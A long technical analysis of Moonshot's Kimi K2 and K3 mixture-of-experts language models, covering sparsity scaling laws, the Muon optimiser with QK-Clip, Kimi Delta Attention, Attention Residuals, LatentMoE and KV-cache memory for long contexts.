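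The same formula implies a best active share for each total size, which falls from 43 percent at 20 billion parameters to 20 percent at one trillion. No developer of a trillion-parameter model would activate 200 billion parameters per token, because the last of them add computation but hardly any quality. Zhao and colleagues therefore also calculate a lower target. They raise the active share one percentage point at a time and stop when another point lowers the loss by less than 0.005. The table compares this target with what developers have built. The targets for A.X K2 and K3 come from applying the same procedure to their sizes.

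| Model | Developer | Total parameters | Active parameters | Active share | Target share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b | OpenAI | 117 billion | 5.1 billion | 4.4% | 7% |
| Qwen3-235B-A22B | Alibaba | 235 billion | 22 billion | 9.4% | 6% |
| GLM-4.5 | Z.ai | 355 billion | 32 billion | 9.0% | 6% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | DeepSeek | 671 billion | 37 billion | 5.5% | 5% |
| A.X K2 | SK Telecom | 688 billion | 33 billion | 4.8% | 5% |
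| Kimi K2 | Moonshot | 1.04 trillion | 32.6 billion | 3.1% | 5% |
| Kimi K3 | Moonshot | 2.8 trillion | 104 billion | 3.7% | 4% |

K2 was sparser than the formula's target, which Zhao and colleagues attribute to a wish to save on training and running costs. K3 is close to its target. That may be a coincidence, since the threshold of 0.005 is arbitrary, and with a threshold of 0.001 the target for K2 rises to 11 percent. SK Telecom made the choice that Moonshot's experiments support. According to the *A.X K2 Technical Report*, it raised the number of experts from 192 to 256 and kept the number of active parameters at 33 billion.

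*Towards Principled Design of Mixture-of-Experts Language Models under Memory and Inference Constraints* (2026) gives a newer formula that predicts an even larger benefit from increasing the total parameter count, N. When the number of experts and the sparsity stay fixed, the loss is proportional to N^-0.052. Going from K2's size to 2.5 trillion parameters would then lower the loss by 4.5 percent, compared with 1.4 percent for the corresponding step in the formula of Zhao and colleagues. Part of the difference is that the newer formula has no floor on the loss, so it predicts larger gains for very large models.

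### When the hardware sets the limit

In *Compute-Optimal Is Not Cluster-Optimal*, Sarkar, Tang and Zha (2026) of Amazon fix the training computation and let the model's total size grow, whereas Zhao and colleagues fix the total size and ask how much of it should be active. Sarkar and colleagues trained models of up to 79 billion parameters and found, as Moonshot had, that the predicted loss keeps falling as models become sparser, throughout the range they tested. Choosing a model by this kind of formula would therefore always mean choosing the sparsest one available.

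The recommendation changes once the formula takes account of real hardware. GPUs never reach their top speed in training, and very sparse models leave them idle more of the time, partly because the GPUs have to send each token to whichever machines hold its experts. In one example, Sarkar and colleagues calculated the best model to train on four servers of Nvidia B200s in five days. The formula alone favoured a model with 1.5 percent of its parameters active, but with less than 4 percent active, the servers could not finish the required computation in time. The best model for that cluster was less sparse, with a predicted loss 0.031 lower than the 1.5-percent model could reach in the same five days. Training runs with up to 250 billion total parameters confirmed that accounting for hardware can reverse the ranking of designs.

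Sarkar and colleagues cite the K2 report as an example of the usual practice, in which a company picks the sparsity from a scaling law and then tunes the hardware separately. That is fair, although Moonshot did stop at a sparsity of 48 with the infrastructure in mind. Their result also means that no single sparsity is best for everyone, because the 4 percent limit applies to four servers over five days and a company with a different cluster would get a different answer.

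Mathematical theory doesn't settle the matter either. *Towards a Statistical Understanding of Mixture-of-Experts* (He, Yang and colleagues, 2026) proves an upper limit on the error of a simplified model whose experts each give one constant answer. The limit is proportional to 1 / ⌊s^(1/d)⌋, where s is the sparsity, d is the number of dimensions of the input, and the brackets mean rounding down. Going from sparsity 48 to 117 cuts the limit by 40 percent with two dimensions but doesn't change it with ten, and language models work with thousands. *Generalization and Scaling Laws for Mixture-of-Experts Transformers* (2026) gives a limit that depends on the active parameters and the amount of data, and the size of the pool adds only a small term for learning where to send each token. Both results are upper limits, so real models may do much better.

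### Recall and reasoning

A model with a lower loss predicts text better on average, but it does not necessarily give better answers. Nakamura, Ishikawa and colleagues (2025) tested whether the two improve together in *Optimal Sparsity of Mixture-of-Experts Language Models for Reasoning Tasks*. They trained many 16-layer models on the same 125 billion tokens, with 8 to 256 experts per layer and 2 to 16 of them active. They then tested the models on trivia and everyday common sense, which they class as memorisation, and on school mathematics, which they class as reasoning.

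As the number of experts grew, the loss fell and scores on the memorisation tests rose. Mathematics scores rose up to a point and then got worse, even though the loss was still falling. Programming scores followed the same pattern in a separate set of models. Nakamura and colleagues tried to fix this with reinforcement learning, and also by having each model answer every question 128 times and taking the most common answer. Both methods raised scores for all the models, but those with too many experts still scored lower than the others.

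Reasoning was best at around 20 training tokens per parameter, counting total rather than active parameters. This is probably because each expert trains on fewer tokens when the pool is larger. On average, each K2 expert was trained on one in 48 tokens, or about 320 billion of the 15.5 trillion. At a sparsity of 117, it would have been trained on about 130 billion.

K2 had only 15 tokens per parameter, and K2.5, with about twice the training data, had roughly 29. A 2.5-trillion-parameter model would need 50 trillion tokens to reach 20 per parameter, and with K2.5's data it would have 12. If the result carries over to models of this size, a much larger K3 with little more data would have gained more in knowledge than in reasoning.

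This finding may not apply to K3. Nakamura and colleagues used a small, fixed amount of text, and they say more data could shift the best design towards sparser models, even for reasoning. K2 Thinking did very well on the AIME despite K2's low ratio of tokens to parameters, though a model with fewer experts might have done as well with less memory. At the same number of tokens per parameter, models with more active experts reasoned better, so a developer who adds experts can limit the harm to reasoning by activating more of them. K3 uses twice as many experts per token as K2, but Moonshot may have had other reasons for that.

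### Getting more from each token

Fifty trillion tokens of good text may be more than anyone can find. Yang made this scarcity a main theme of his talk in March 2026. As Hamamoto retells it, Yang asked his audience to suppose the world's high-quality text runs out at 5 trillion tokens. A model that learned twice as much from each token would then do as well as if it had 10 trillion. Yang argued that using data better raises the limit of what a model can learn, as well as saving money.

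Moonshot works on this in several ways. One is Muon, a method for adjusting the parameters during training, and another is having a language model rewrite good texts in different styles. Moonshot tested rewriting by training an early version of K2 on encyclopedia text and then asking it factual questions. The model answered 23.8 percent correctly after ten passes over the original text, compared with 28.9 percent after one pass over each of ten rewritten versions. Rewriting has limits, and Moonshot rewrote each of its large collections at most twice.

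A larger model also gets more from each token, reaching a lower loss on the same text. In its K2 launch post, *Kimi K2*, Moonshot gives this as its reason for making K2 sparser than the DeepSeek design it started from. Estimated training computation grows with both the number of active parameters and the number of tokens, so a company that gains computing power but no more good text can use it for a larger active count, for repeating or rewriting the text, or for reinforcement learning afterwards. Moonshot's staff had described a similar imbalance in January.

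Scarce data is an argument for a larger model, but Nakamura and colleagues' results suggest that a larger model needs more data to reason well. Both can be true, because the argument from scarcity is strongest for increasing the number of active parameters, while their finding applies mainly to adding inactive experts.

### The case for smaller models

The opposing view is that a smaller, cheaper model serves most uses better, even if a very large one scores higher. Someone who wants emails sorted or a short document summarised gains little from a model's ability to work on research problems for hours, but still has to pay for it. Some of Moonshot's users had already asked for a model small enough that they could run it themselves.

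GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, is the best-known example on this side. It is in the same family as GLM-5, which has 744 billion parameters. *Kimi K3 Reveals How a Giant Frontier AI Model Works*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, gives July 2026 scores on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index of 51 for GLM-5.2, 57 for K3 and 60 for the leader, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. K2.6 had scored 54 in April, so the scale has evidently changed and the April and July scores are not comparable. If GLM-5.2 is about as large as GLM-5, K3 has nearly four times as many parameters and scores six points more, a gain that for many buyers would be too small to justify the extra size.

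Supporters of large models can answer that six points matter a great deal in long tasks. Suppose one model gets each step of a job right 99 percent of the time and another 99.5 percent. Over 100 steps, if neither can correct its mistakes, the first finishes 37 percent of jobs without an error and the second 61 percent. The more accurate model may then cost less per finished job, even if it costs more per token. K3 scored 53 percent on AutomationBench-AA, a test of automated work across business software, which was the highest score of any model, open or closed. Moonshot designed K3 for long tasks of this kind.

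Comparing K3 with GLM-5.2 doesn't isolate the effect of size, because the two models come from different companies with different data and training methods. The K2 versions also improved a great deal without getting larger. Moonshot AI reports that K3 turns computation into quality about 2.5 times as efficiently as K2, and credits the architecture, data and training recipe together. A fair test would compare two models from one developer that differ only in size.

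The index also doesn't show how much everyday work a smaller model could do equally well, and the claim about "most uses" depends on that. The claim is probably true of most requests, but not of the hardest and most valuable ones. Moonshot was competing for those harder requests, and it already had K2.5 and K2.6 to sell as cheaper products.

A more radical objection is that size is the wrong thing to add. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *The Capability Convergence Hypothesis*, argue that what a model can do with a long text depends on how it reaches earlier tokens. They trained a tiny model that had to store everything it read in 64 numbers, and it got 99.4 percent of exact look-ups wrong. With one layer of ordinary attention added, it got all of them right. The comparison was uneven because the extra layer also gave the model more memory, and both models were far too small to show how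 trillion-parameter models behave. The argument is also compatible with a large K3, which combines fixed-size memory with attention.

### The rivals in April and May 2026

By the time the claim about K3 surfaced, Moonshot no longer had the largest open-weight model. DeepSeek V4 Pro has 1.6 trillion parameters, and so does LongCat-2.0, from Moonshot's investor Meituan. Z.ai's GLM-5 is smaller than K2, at 744 billion.

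Going from K2's 1.04 trillion parameters to 2.5 trillion would be a 2.4-fold increase, similar to those of Moonshot's rivals. DeepSeek's new model had 2.4 times as many parameters as its previous one, and GLM-5 was 2.1 times as large as GLM-4.5. The claimed size was therefore normal for a new generation of Chinese models that spring, and believable whether the post was a leak or a guess. Even larger models were said to be on the way, including a 2.7-trillion-parameter model from MiniMax and a 10-trillion-parameter model from ByteDance, the owner of TikTok.

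Moonshot most wanted to match the leading models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, but those companies do not disclose their models' sizes. Outsiders could compare scores and prices but could not tell how much of the lead came from size. Moonshot could conclude from its own experiments that a larger model would be better, but it could not tell how large the model had to be to catch up.

Being the largest also had some value in itself. Moonshot AI's launch post for K3 says its models had "set the upper bound of open-model sizes" for nine of the previous twelve months. Counted from K2's release in July 2025, those nine months end in April 2026, when the open-weight DeepSeek V4 Pro appeared. Since Moonshot keeps this count, it probably noticed when it lost the record, and any open-weight model with more than 1.6 trillion parameters would have regained it at the time.

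## Which of Moonshot's published methods could make such a model work?

Before the claim about K3 appeared, Moonshot had published three methods that a much larger model could use. MuonClip keeps training stable, Kimi Delta Attention (KDA) reduces the computation needed to process long inputs, and Attention Residuals (AttnRes) lets each layer draw selectively on the outputs of earlier layers. Only MuonClip had been shown to work at the trillion-parameter scale, because Moonshot had trained K2 with it. The largest models in the published tests of KDA and AttnRes had 48 billion parameters.

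### Muon

Each training step begins with the gradient, which measures how a small change in each parameter would affect the model's error. AdamW, a widely used training algorithm, then sets the step size for each parameter separately. Muon, which Jordan and colleagues introduced in 2024, works on a whole table of parameters at once. The gradient for a table usually mixes a few strong patterns of change with many weak ones, and Muon makes them all about equally strong.

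Suppose a table of four parameters has a gradient of 5.05 and 4.95 in the first row and 4.95 and 5.05 in the second. This gradient is the sum of two patterns. In one, with strength 10, all four parameters move together. In the other, with strength 0.1, the two on the diagonal move one way and the other two move the opposite way. AdamW would move all four parameters by roughly the same amount, and the weaker pattern would almost disappear. Muon sets both strengths to 1, so the patterns add up to 1 and 0 in the first row and 0 and 1 in the second.

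Weak patterns can matter because they may carry information about things that are rare in the training text. *Muon in Associative Memory Learning* (2026) analyses a simplified learning problem in which some facts appear much more often than others. In that problem, Muon makes progress on frequent and rare facts more even, and experiments with small language models were consistent with this result.

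Moonshot adapted Muon for large models in a 2025 paper, *Muon is Scalable for LLM Training*. According to *MuonAll* (2025), the company made two additions, weight decay and a correction to the size of the updates. With both, a training step looks like this:

Mₜ = μMₜ₋₁ + Gₜ

Wₜ = Wₜ₋₁ − η(0.2 × √max(n, m) × orth(Mₜ) + λWₜ₋₁)

Here W is a table of n by m parameters, G is its gradient, and M is a running total that smooths the gradient over many steps. "Orth" stands for the evening-out, which Muon approximates with a few matrix multiplications, and η sets the overall step size. The term with λ is weight decay, which pulls every parameter slightly towards zero so that none grows indefinitely. The factor 0.2 × √max(n, m) brings the updates to about the usual size of AdamW's. In one of K2's expert tables, with 7,168 by 2,048 parameters, the evened-out numbers are typically around 0.012, and the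 factor raises them to 0.2.

Moonshot tested this version on Moonlight, a mixture-of-experts model with 16 billion parameters, 3 billion of them active, trained on 5.7 trillion tokens. With the same computation and model size, Muon did substantially better than AdamW. But when Moonshot used Muon to fine-tune a public model, it only matched AdamW.

Researchers outside Moonshot later confirmed the main result on larger models. *SOAP, Muon, and Beyond* (2026) compared Muon with AdamW on mixture-of-experts models with 30 billion and 72 billion parameters, and Muon matched or beat AdamW on both. Unlike AdamW, Muon also kept improving as the batch of text in each training step grew, and large batches help spread training over many GPUs. These runs used about 5 × 10²² FLOP, roughly one sixtieth of the compute used in K2's main run.

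### Attention scores above 1,000

When Moonshot scaled up Muon, it caused a problem in attention. For every token, an attention head computes three lists of numbers: a query, a key and a value. It multiplies the current token's query by each earlier token's key, number by number, and adds up the products to get a score for that earlier token. It then divides the scores by a constant, converts them into weights that add up to 1, and takes the weighted average of the values.

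The conversion is exponential, so a token that scores 10 points more than another gets about 22,000 times its weight. If scores reach the hundreds, a head may put nearly all its weight on one token, and a small change in the parameters can shift that weight to a different token. Training then tends to become unstable.

*Kimi K2* reports such a case. Moonshot trained a model with 53 billion total and 9 billion active parameters using ordinary Muon, and its highest attention score soon passed 1,000. Scores at that level often lead to loss spikes (sudden jumps in the model's error) and occasionally ruin a training run. In Moonshot's experiments, this happened more often with Muon than with AdamW.

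Two existing remedies did not suit K2. One caps the scores after the head has computed them, but the products of queries and keys can still keep growing before the cap is applied. The other normalises every query and key to a standard length. This doesn't work with K2's multi-head latent attention (MLA), which saves memory by storing keys and values in compressed form, because the model never fully reconstructs its keys when it generates text.

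Moonshot's solution, QK-Clip, shrinks the parameters that produce the queries and keys. After each training step, the algorithm looks up S_max, the highest score that a head produced on the current batch of text, and calculates

γ = min(1, τ / S_max)

The threshold τ was 100 for K2. A head whose highest score is 80 gets γ = 1 and stays as it is. A head that reached 400 gets γ = 0.25, so the algorithm multiplies both its query parameters and its key parameters by 0.5, the square root of 0.25. The same text would now produce a highest score of about 100.

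Moonshot calculates γ separately for each head because only a few heads had exploding scores, and clipping all of them would have needlessly disturbed the others. MLA complicates this slightly because all heads in a layer share one part of the key. For that part, the algorithm leaves the key unchanged and multiplies the head's query by the full γ.

MuonClip combines Muon with QK-Clip. During K2's training, the highest attention score rose early to the clip's threshold of 100 and stayed there until about 30 percent of the way through, then began to fall although the threshold had not changed. K2 trained on all 15.5 trillion tokens without a loss spike. This shows that Muon with the clip can train a trillion-parameter model, and in smaller experiments clipping did not make the model worse. Moonshot did not train a second K2 without the clip, so the smooth run alone does not prove that K2 needed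 it.

The remaining doubt was how much Muon would slow the training of even larger models. *Dion* (2025) estimated that for Llama 3 405B, a dense model from Meta, Muon's extra calculations would be a bottleneck even if the GPUs could exchange data instantly, because existing software repeated much of the same work on many GPUs. *Dion3* (2026) attributed Moonshot's success partly to favourable circumstances. The training software of the time happened to store parameters in a way that suited Muon, K2's many small experts kept the tables small, and Moonshot's way of distributing the model spread Muon's work with little communication.

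Two of those three circumstances would probably also have held for a larger K3. Adding experts to go from one trillion to 2.5 trillion parameters creates more tables but not larger ones. Muon therefore requires more computation, but Moonshot could divide it among more GPUs.

### Kimi Delta Attention

KDA is a form of linear attention, which replaces the growing store of keys and values with a memory of fixed size. In *Kimi Linear* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2025), which introduced KDA, each head's memory is a table S of 128 by 128 numbers. Each row belongs to one of the key's 128 numbers, or channels.

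The simplest kind of linear attention adds every new association between a key and a value to the table:

Sₜ = Sₜ₋₁ + kₜvₜᵀ

The head reads the table by multiplying it by a query. This version never removes anything from the table, so if a key first comes with the value 1 and later with the value 4, reading with that key returns 5. The developers of SGLang give the example of a text in which a man lives in Beijing and then moves to Shanghai. If asked where he lives, a model with this kind of memory is likely to return a blend of the two cities.

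KDA corrects the old entry and also lets it fade. Its update has two steps:

uₜ = βₜ(vₜ − (DₜSₜ₋₁)ᵀkₜ)

Sₜ = DₜSₜ₋₁ + kₜuₜᵀ

Dₜ contains a retention factor between 0 and 1 for each channel, and multiplying the old memory Sₜ₋₁ by Dₜ fades it. The faded memory returns (DₜSₜ₋₁)ᵀkₜ for the new key kₜ. KDA subtracts this from the new value vₜ and multiplies the difference by βₜ, a number between 0 and 1 that sets how strongly to correct the memory. The model computes new retention factors and a new βₜ for every token.

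In a simplified example, the memory has two channels, which hold 2 and 6, and each value is a single number. The retention factors are 1 and 0.5, so the memory fades to 2 and 3. For the new key, (0.6, 0.8), it returns 0.6 × 2 + 0.8 × 3 = 3.6. If the new value is 5.6, the difference is 2, and with βₜ = 0.5 the correction uₜ is 1. KDA then adds 0.6 to the first channel and 0.8 to the second, which gives 2.6 and 3.8. Reading with the same key now returns 4.6, halfway between the old answer and the new value. With βₜ = 1, it would return the new value, 5.6.

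Most of this existed before Moonshot's paper. DeltaNet already stored only the difference, and its successor, Gated DeltaNet, added forgetting, but with one retention factor for a head's entire memory. KDA has a separate factor for each channel, so a head can keep some kinds of information for a long time and quickly drop others. The strength of the correction is still one number per head and token, as *Linear Attention Architectures* (2026) points out.

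Zhang and colleagues first tested KDA on three artificial tasks, including repeating a random sequence backwards, with sequences of 256 to 2,048 tokens. KDA was the most accurate of the linear methods on every task, and it learned much faster than Gated DeltaNet on two of them.

However, no update rule can give a fixed-size memory unlimited capacity. Two associations don't interfere if their keys are at right angles, but if the angle is 60 degrees, reading one value also returns half of the other. A space of 128 dimensions has room for only 128 keys at right angles to one another, and a text of a million tokens contains far more than 128 things worth remembering.

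### Three layers of KDA to one of full attention

Moonshot therefore kept some conventional attention. In Kimi Linear, one full-attention layer, which uses MLA, follows every three KDA layers. In *Hybrid Attention*, Raschka describes this as a division of work in which KDA compresses the history and MLA can look back at specific earlier tokens.

To find the ratio, Zhang and colleagues trained 16-layer models with the same amount of computation and compared their perplexity on unseen text. Perplexity is e raised to the power of the loss, so lower is better. A perplexity of 5.65 corresponds to the uncertainty of choosing the next token from 5.65 equally likely ones.

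| KDA layers per full-attention layer | Perplexity on unseen text |
|---|---|
| 0 (full attention only) | 5.77 |
| 1 | 5.66 |
| 3 | 5.65 |
| 7 | 5.70 |
| 15 | 5.82 |

Ratios of one and three linear layers to each full one are practically tied, and Moonshot chose three because it takes fewer computing resources to run. That choice is not unusual. *A Systematic Analysis of Hybrid Linear Attention* (2025), which predates KDA, recommends three to six based on its own models.

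The fading also encodes the order of the text, because older entries have faded more times, so Moonshot could leave out the position signals that full-attention layers normally need. The model averaged 54.5 on long-text tests without these signals, compared with 51.8 with them.

The main experiment compared models that each had 48 billion parameters, 3 billion of them active. Moonshot trained them on the same 1.4 trillion tokens and varied only the attention mechanism. The table shows their scores on inputs of up to 128,000 tokens.

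| Test | Full attention | Kimi Linear |
|---|---|---|
| RULER | 81.3 | 84.3 |
| MRCR | 22.6 | 29.6 |
| RepoQA | 63.0 | 68.5 |
| LongBench V2 | 36.1 | 35.0 |
| Frames | 60.5 | 58.8 |
| Average of all eight scores | 52.2 | 54.5 |

Kimi Linear did better than full attention in most comparisons, including many on short texts, where one might have expected the method that needs less computation to lose. But the abstract of *Kimi Linear* overstates this result by claiming a sizeable lead on every task. Full attention did better on LongBench V2 and Frames, and after fine-tuning it also led on EvalPlus, a programming test, by 62.6 to 61.0. A third model, with Gated DeltaNet in place of KDA, averaged only 51.2 on the long texts, so the separate retention factors apparently matter.

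Kimi Linear's cache is up to 75 percent smaller because three quarters of its layers no longer need a growing cache. At 4,000 to 16,000 tokens, it takes about as long to read its input as a model with full attention. At one million tokens it reads 2.9 times as fast, and Moonshot AI's code documentation, *Kimi Linear*, reports a 6.3-fold gain in writing speed. Part of the gain in writing speed comes from using the memory freed by the smaller cache to serve more requests at once, so a single user with a GPU to spare would gain less.

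### Attention Residuals

AttnRes applies a similar idea to a model's layers. In an ordinary model, each layer receives the sum of the token's original representation and the outputs of all earlier layers, all with a weight of 1.

*Attention Residuals*, which Moonshot published on 16 March 2026, describes two problems that arise as models get deeper. The sum of the layers' outputs keeps growing, so each new output changes it less, and late layers have to learn larger and larger outputs to have any influence. A late layer also cannot recover what a particular early layer contributed, because that contribution is mixed with all the others.

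AttnRes replaces the sum with a weighted average:

hₗ = Σ αᵢ→ₗ vᵢ

In this formula, hₗ is the input to layer l, v₀ is the token's original representation, and the other vᵢ are the outputs of earlier layers. To find the weights, AttnRes scales each vᵢ to a standard size and multiplies it by wₗ, a list of numbers learned in training for layer l. It then turns the scores into weights as an attention head does. If three earlier outputs score 2, 0 and 1, they get weights of 0.67, 0.09 and 0.24. The list wₗ is the same for every token, but the outputs differ, so the weights do too. Moonshot starts training with every wₗ at zero, which makes all the weights equal and keeps the model stable at first.

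The method adds very few parameters but takes up memory and network capacity. Developers usually split a large model's layers across several groups of GPUs. With an ordinary sum, each group sends the next a single list of numbers per token, but with full AttnRes it must send the outputs of all the layers so far. To reduce this load, Moonshot developed Block AttnRes, which divides the layers into about eight blocks. Within a block, outputs add up as before. Each layer then takes a weighted average of the original representation, the sums of the earlier blocks and the running sum of its own block.

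Moonshot compared several versions on a 16-layer model.

| Version | Loss |
|---|---|
| Ordinary sum | 1.766 |
| Access to the original representation and only the eight latest outputs | 1.764 |
| Learned weights that are the same for every token | 1.749 |
| Block AttnRes | 1.746 |
| Full AttnRes | 1.737 |

Using only the eight latest outputs brought almost no gain, so access to distant layers was clearly important. The benefit of adapting the weights to each token is less clear. Moonshot calls this adaptation essential, partly because DenseFormer, an older method with fixed weights, did no better than the ordinary sum. But Moonshot's own version with fixed weights gave more than half of full AttnRes's improvement and came close to Block AttnRes.

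Moonshot then trained models of five sizes, from 194 million to 528 million active parameters, with settings it had tuned for the ordinary design. Block AttnRes lowered the loss by 0.020 to 0.026 at every size. According to curves fitted to the results, an ordinary model would need 1.25 times the computation to match the loss of one with Block AttnRes.

The last test trained the 48-billion-parameter Kimi Linear design on 1.4 trillion tokens, with and without Block AttnRes. With Block AttnRes, the score on GPQA-Diamond, a test of difficult science questions, rose from 36.9 to 44.4 percent. Scores also rose from 53.5 to 57.1 on a mathematics test and from 59.1 to 62.2 in programming. Factual knowledge scores rose by only one or two points, and the MMLU-Pro score stayed at 52.2. The largest of these gains, on GPQA-Diamond, amounts to about 15 more correct answers on a test of 198 questions,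 so some of it may be luck. The overall improvement is less likely to be due to chance, because scores rose on 14 of the 15 tests.

Block AttnRes lengthened training by less than 4 percent and slowed the model by less than 2 percent in typical use. For an input of 128,000 tokens, the block sums take up 15 GB, which Moonshot divides among several GPUs. These are small drawbacks for a method that saves about a fifth of the training computation. By November 2026, another developer had adopted Block AttnRes in an 80-billion-parameter model, according to *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026).

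### What could models of 48 billion parameters show?

For each method, the table lists the largest model on which Moonshot had published results by April 2026. Training computation is calculated as 6 FLOP per active parameter per token.

| Method | Total / active parameters | Training tokens | Training computation |
|---|---|---|---|
| MuonClip | 1.04 trillion / 32.6 billion | 15.5 trillion | 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP |
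| KDA | 48 billion / 3 billion | 5.7 trillion | 1 × 10²³ FLOP |
| AttnRes | 48 billion / 3 billion | 1.4 trillion | 2.5 × 10²² FLOP |

The KDA row is for the version of Kimi Linear that Moonshot released for download. The comparison of Kimi Linear with full attention used 1.4 trillion training tokens, as did the AttnRes test. A 2.5-trillion-parameter model that used the same share of its parameters per token as K2, and trained on as many tokens, would need almost 300 times the computation of either comparison.

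Some of the results carry over to a larger model because they follow from the design. A KDA layer's memory doesn't grow with the length of the text, whether the model has 48 billion parameters or 2.5 trillion. Replacing three quarters of the full-attention layers with KDA layers therefore removes three quarters of the cache that grows with the text, at any model size.

The improvements in quality are less certain because they depend on extending a trend. For AttnRes, the fitted curves for loss as a function of computation C, measured in units of 8.64 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, are:

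ordinary model: loss = 1.891 × C^−0.057

Block AttnRes: loss = 1.870 × C^−0.058

At the largest size in that series, these curves give the 1.25-fold advantage. K2's main run used about 6,000 times as much computation, and extending the curves that far gives an advantage of nearly 1.5-fold. If the second exponent were also 0.057, the advantage would be about 1.2-fold at every size. Experiments with five small models can't reliably settle the third decimal place of an exponent, so they suggest that AttnRes would still help in a very large model but don't give a good estimate of how much.

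Small models are least informative about stability, because some failures appear only above a certain size. Moonshot had seen this twice, when exploding attention scores became a serious problem for Muon as the models grew and when its first attempt to scale up Kimi Linear failed. The team said it had since solved the Kimi Linear problem, but outsiders could not verify this in April because Moonshot published no results from a larger model with KDA before K3.

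The tests show that the methods work together. Moonshot trained Kimi Linear with MuonClip, then added AttnRes to the Kimi Linear design and trained the result with Muon. By March 2026 it therefore had a small model with most of the components of a new generation, which is stronger evidence than successful tests of the three methods separately would have been.

Moonshot's published methods made the claimed size of 2.5 trillion parameters more believable mainly by removing reasons to think that the company could not train such a model. They did not suggest that size in particular. Neither KDA nor AttnRes changes the experts, which hold nearly all the parameters, and both would have been just as useful in another one-trillion-parameter model.

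### What K3 adopted

K3 uses KDA and AttnRes largely as Moonshot had published them. It has 93 layers, 69 with KDA and 24 with MLA, and Block AttnRes divides them into eight blocks. K2 had 61 layers of the same width. The AttnRes experiments had shown that the method shifts the best design towards deeper, narrower models, which may partly explain K3's greater depth.

Moonshot did change one detail of KDA. In K3, no retention factor can fall below about 0.007. GPUs process long inputs in chunks, which involves dividing by the accumulated retention factors. If a factor is close to zero, the result becomes too large for the GPU's fastest circuits. The limit lets the whole calculation run on those circuits.

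For training, Moonshot AI names Per-Head Muon, an extension that applies Muon to each attention head separately. The launch post does not mention QK-Clip.

K3's experts use a design called Stable LatentMoE, which was not among the methods Moonshot published before the release. In K2, the router sends an expert the full representation of a token, a list of 7,168 numbers. K3's router still uses the full list to choose the experts, but the model then compresses it to 3,584 numbers before sending it to them. The model then expands the experts' combined output back to 7,168 numbers.

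LatentMoE's compression halves the data that GPUs exchange when they send tokens to experts, and it halves the size of each expert compared with one that works at full width. K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters and 896 experts in each of 92 layers, so each expert has at most 34 million parameters, compared with 44 million in K2. Of Moonshot's methods, LatentMoE therefore affects K3's size most directly, because it let Moonshot use more than three times as many experts as K2 without tripling the total number of parameters. Smaller weight matrices also suit Muon, and *SOAP, Muon, and Beyond* found that Muon works well with a 72-billion-parameter LatentMoE model.

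The word "stable" refers to several additions. According to *Dissecting the Kimi K3 Technical Report*, Moonshot added normalisation steps and gave the experts an activation function with a ceiling, so that very large numbers cannot build up as a token passes through the model. Moonshot also changed how the router distributes tokens. Without correction, a router tends to overload a few experts and leave others idle, which wastes parameters and makes GPUs wait for one another.

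DeepSeek-V3 corrects this by adding a bias to each expert's score and raising or lowering it in small fixed steps, so the biases can lag when the load changes quickly. K3 uses quantile balancing, which calculates the biases directly from the distribution of the scores. K3 uses 16 of its 896 experts for each token, so under an even load each expert processes about 1.8 percent of the tokens. In effect, the method chooses each expert's bias so that this share of tokens scores high enough to reach it.

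### The 2.5-fold gain in efficiency

Moonshot AI reports a 2.5-fold gain in "scaling efficiency". *Kimi K3 Reveals How a Giant Frontier AI Model Works* interprets this to mean that K2's methods would need about 2.5 times as much training computation to produce an equally good model.

On the curve for ordinary models in the AttnRes tests, multiplying the computation by 2.5 lowers the loss by only about 5 percent. An equivalent gain would still have been valuable to Moonshot, which had fewer chips than its American rivals. K3 uses 3.2 times as many active parameters per token as K2, so training it on the same number of tokens would take a little over three times the computation. With the gain, that would be equivalent to about eight times the computation used to train K2.

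The gain is hard to divide among the architecture, the data and the training recipe. If AttnRes still contributed a factor of 1.25 at K3's size, and if the separate gains multiply, everything else would have to account for a factor of two. K3's sparsity is only slightly higher than K2's, so it probably explains little of that. Better data may explain a good deal, in which case the published methods contributed less than a reader of the launch post might think. The gain applies only to training, and K3 needs more computation than K2 to generate each token.

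This figure, which Moonshot published in July, is a ratio between two ways of training. It is also unrelated to the 2.5 trillion parameters in the anonymous account's pre-release report.

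## Was computing power the main obstacle?

According to the April post, a lack of computing power, not of technique, made it uncertain whether the public would get a window far beyond one million tokens. A lack of computing power fits what Moonshot had said in November 2025, when it called a one-million-token window too expensive to offer. The claim that technique was not an obstacle is doubtful, because the hardware that a long window needs depends heavily on the model's design. With the mix of attention layers that Moonshot later used in K3, a model of K2's size could hold one million tokens in the memory that K2 needs for 256,000.

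### The memory behind a long conversation

The KV cache holds the keys and values of earlier tokens so the model doesn't have to recompute them for each new token. The cache grows with every token, and each conversation needs its own.

K2 uses the same compressed attention as DeepSeek-V3. For each token, a layer stores one list of 512 numbers that all its attention heads share, and 64 more numbers that encode the token's position. A copy of K2.5's configuration on Hugging Face lists 61 layers and the same 64 position numbers. At 2 bytes per number, the cache needs

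61 × (512 + 64) × 2 = 70,272 bytes per token

*KV-LTM* (2026) gives the same calculation for models built like DeepSeek-V3, and DeepSeek's own figure, in *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (2025), is 70 KB per token. A conversation that fills K2's 256,000-token window therefore takes up 18 GB of memory. At one million tokens, it would take up 70 GB, half the memory of an H200.

K2's cache was already small by the standards of the time. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B needs 516 KB per token, seven times as much as K2, although it has less than half as many parameters. Llama-2-13B, an older and much smaller Meta model, would need 104.9 GB for 128,000 tokens, compared with 8.8 GB for DeepSeek-V2, according to *The KV Cache Is the New Memory Wall* (2026). Cache size depends on the number of layers and the type of attention, so the memory needed for a long window could not be estimated from the April post's figure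 of 2.5 trillion parameters.

### Full attention in a quarter of the layers

If K2 had full attention in only 15 of its 61 layers and KDA in the rest, its cache would grow by 17,280 bytes per token. One million tokens would take up about 17.5 GB, including the fixed memory of the KDA layers.

Moonshot was testing a model like this by April 2026. *Prefill-as-a-Service* (2026), a paper from Moonshot and Tsinghua University, reports measurements of an internal model with one trillion parameters and three KDA layers to each full-attention layer. The model's cache grew from 0.74 GB at 32,000 tokens to 2.43 GB at 128,000, or about 17 KB per additional token, which is almost exactly what 15 full-attention layers need. The measurements stop at 128,000 tokens and cover only speed and memory, not whether the model gave good answers.

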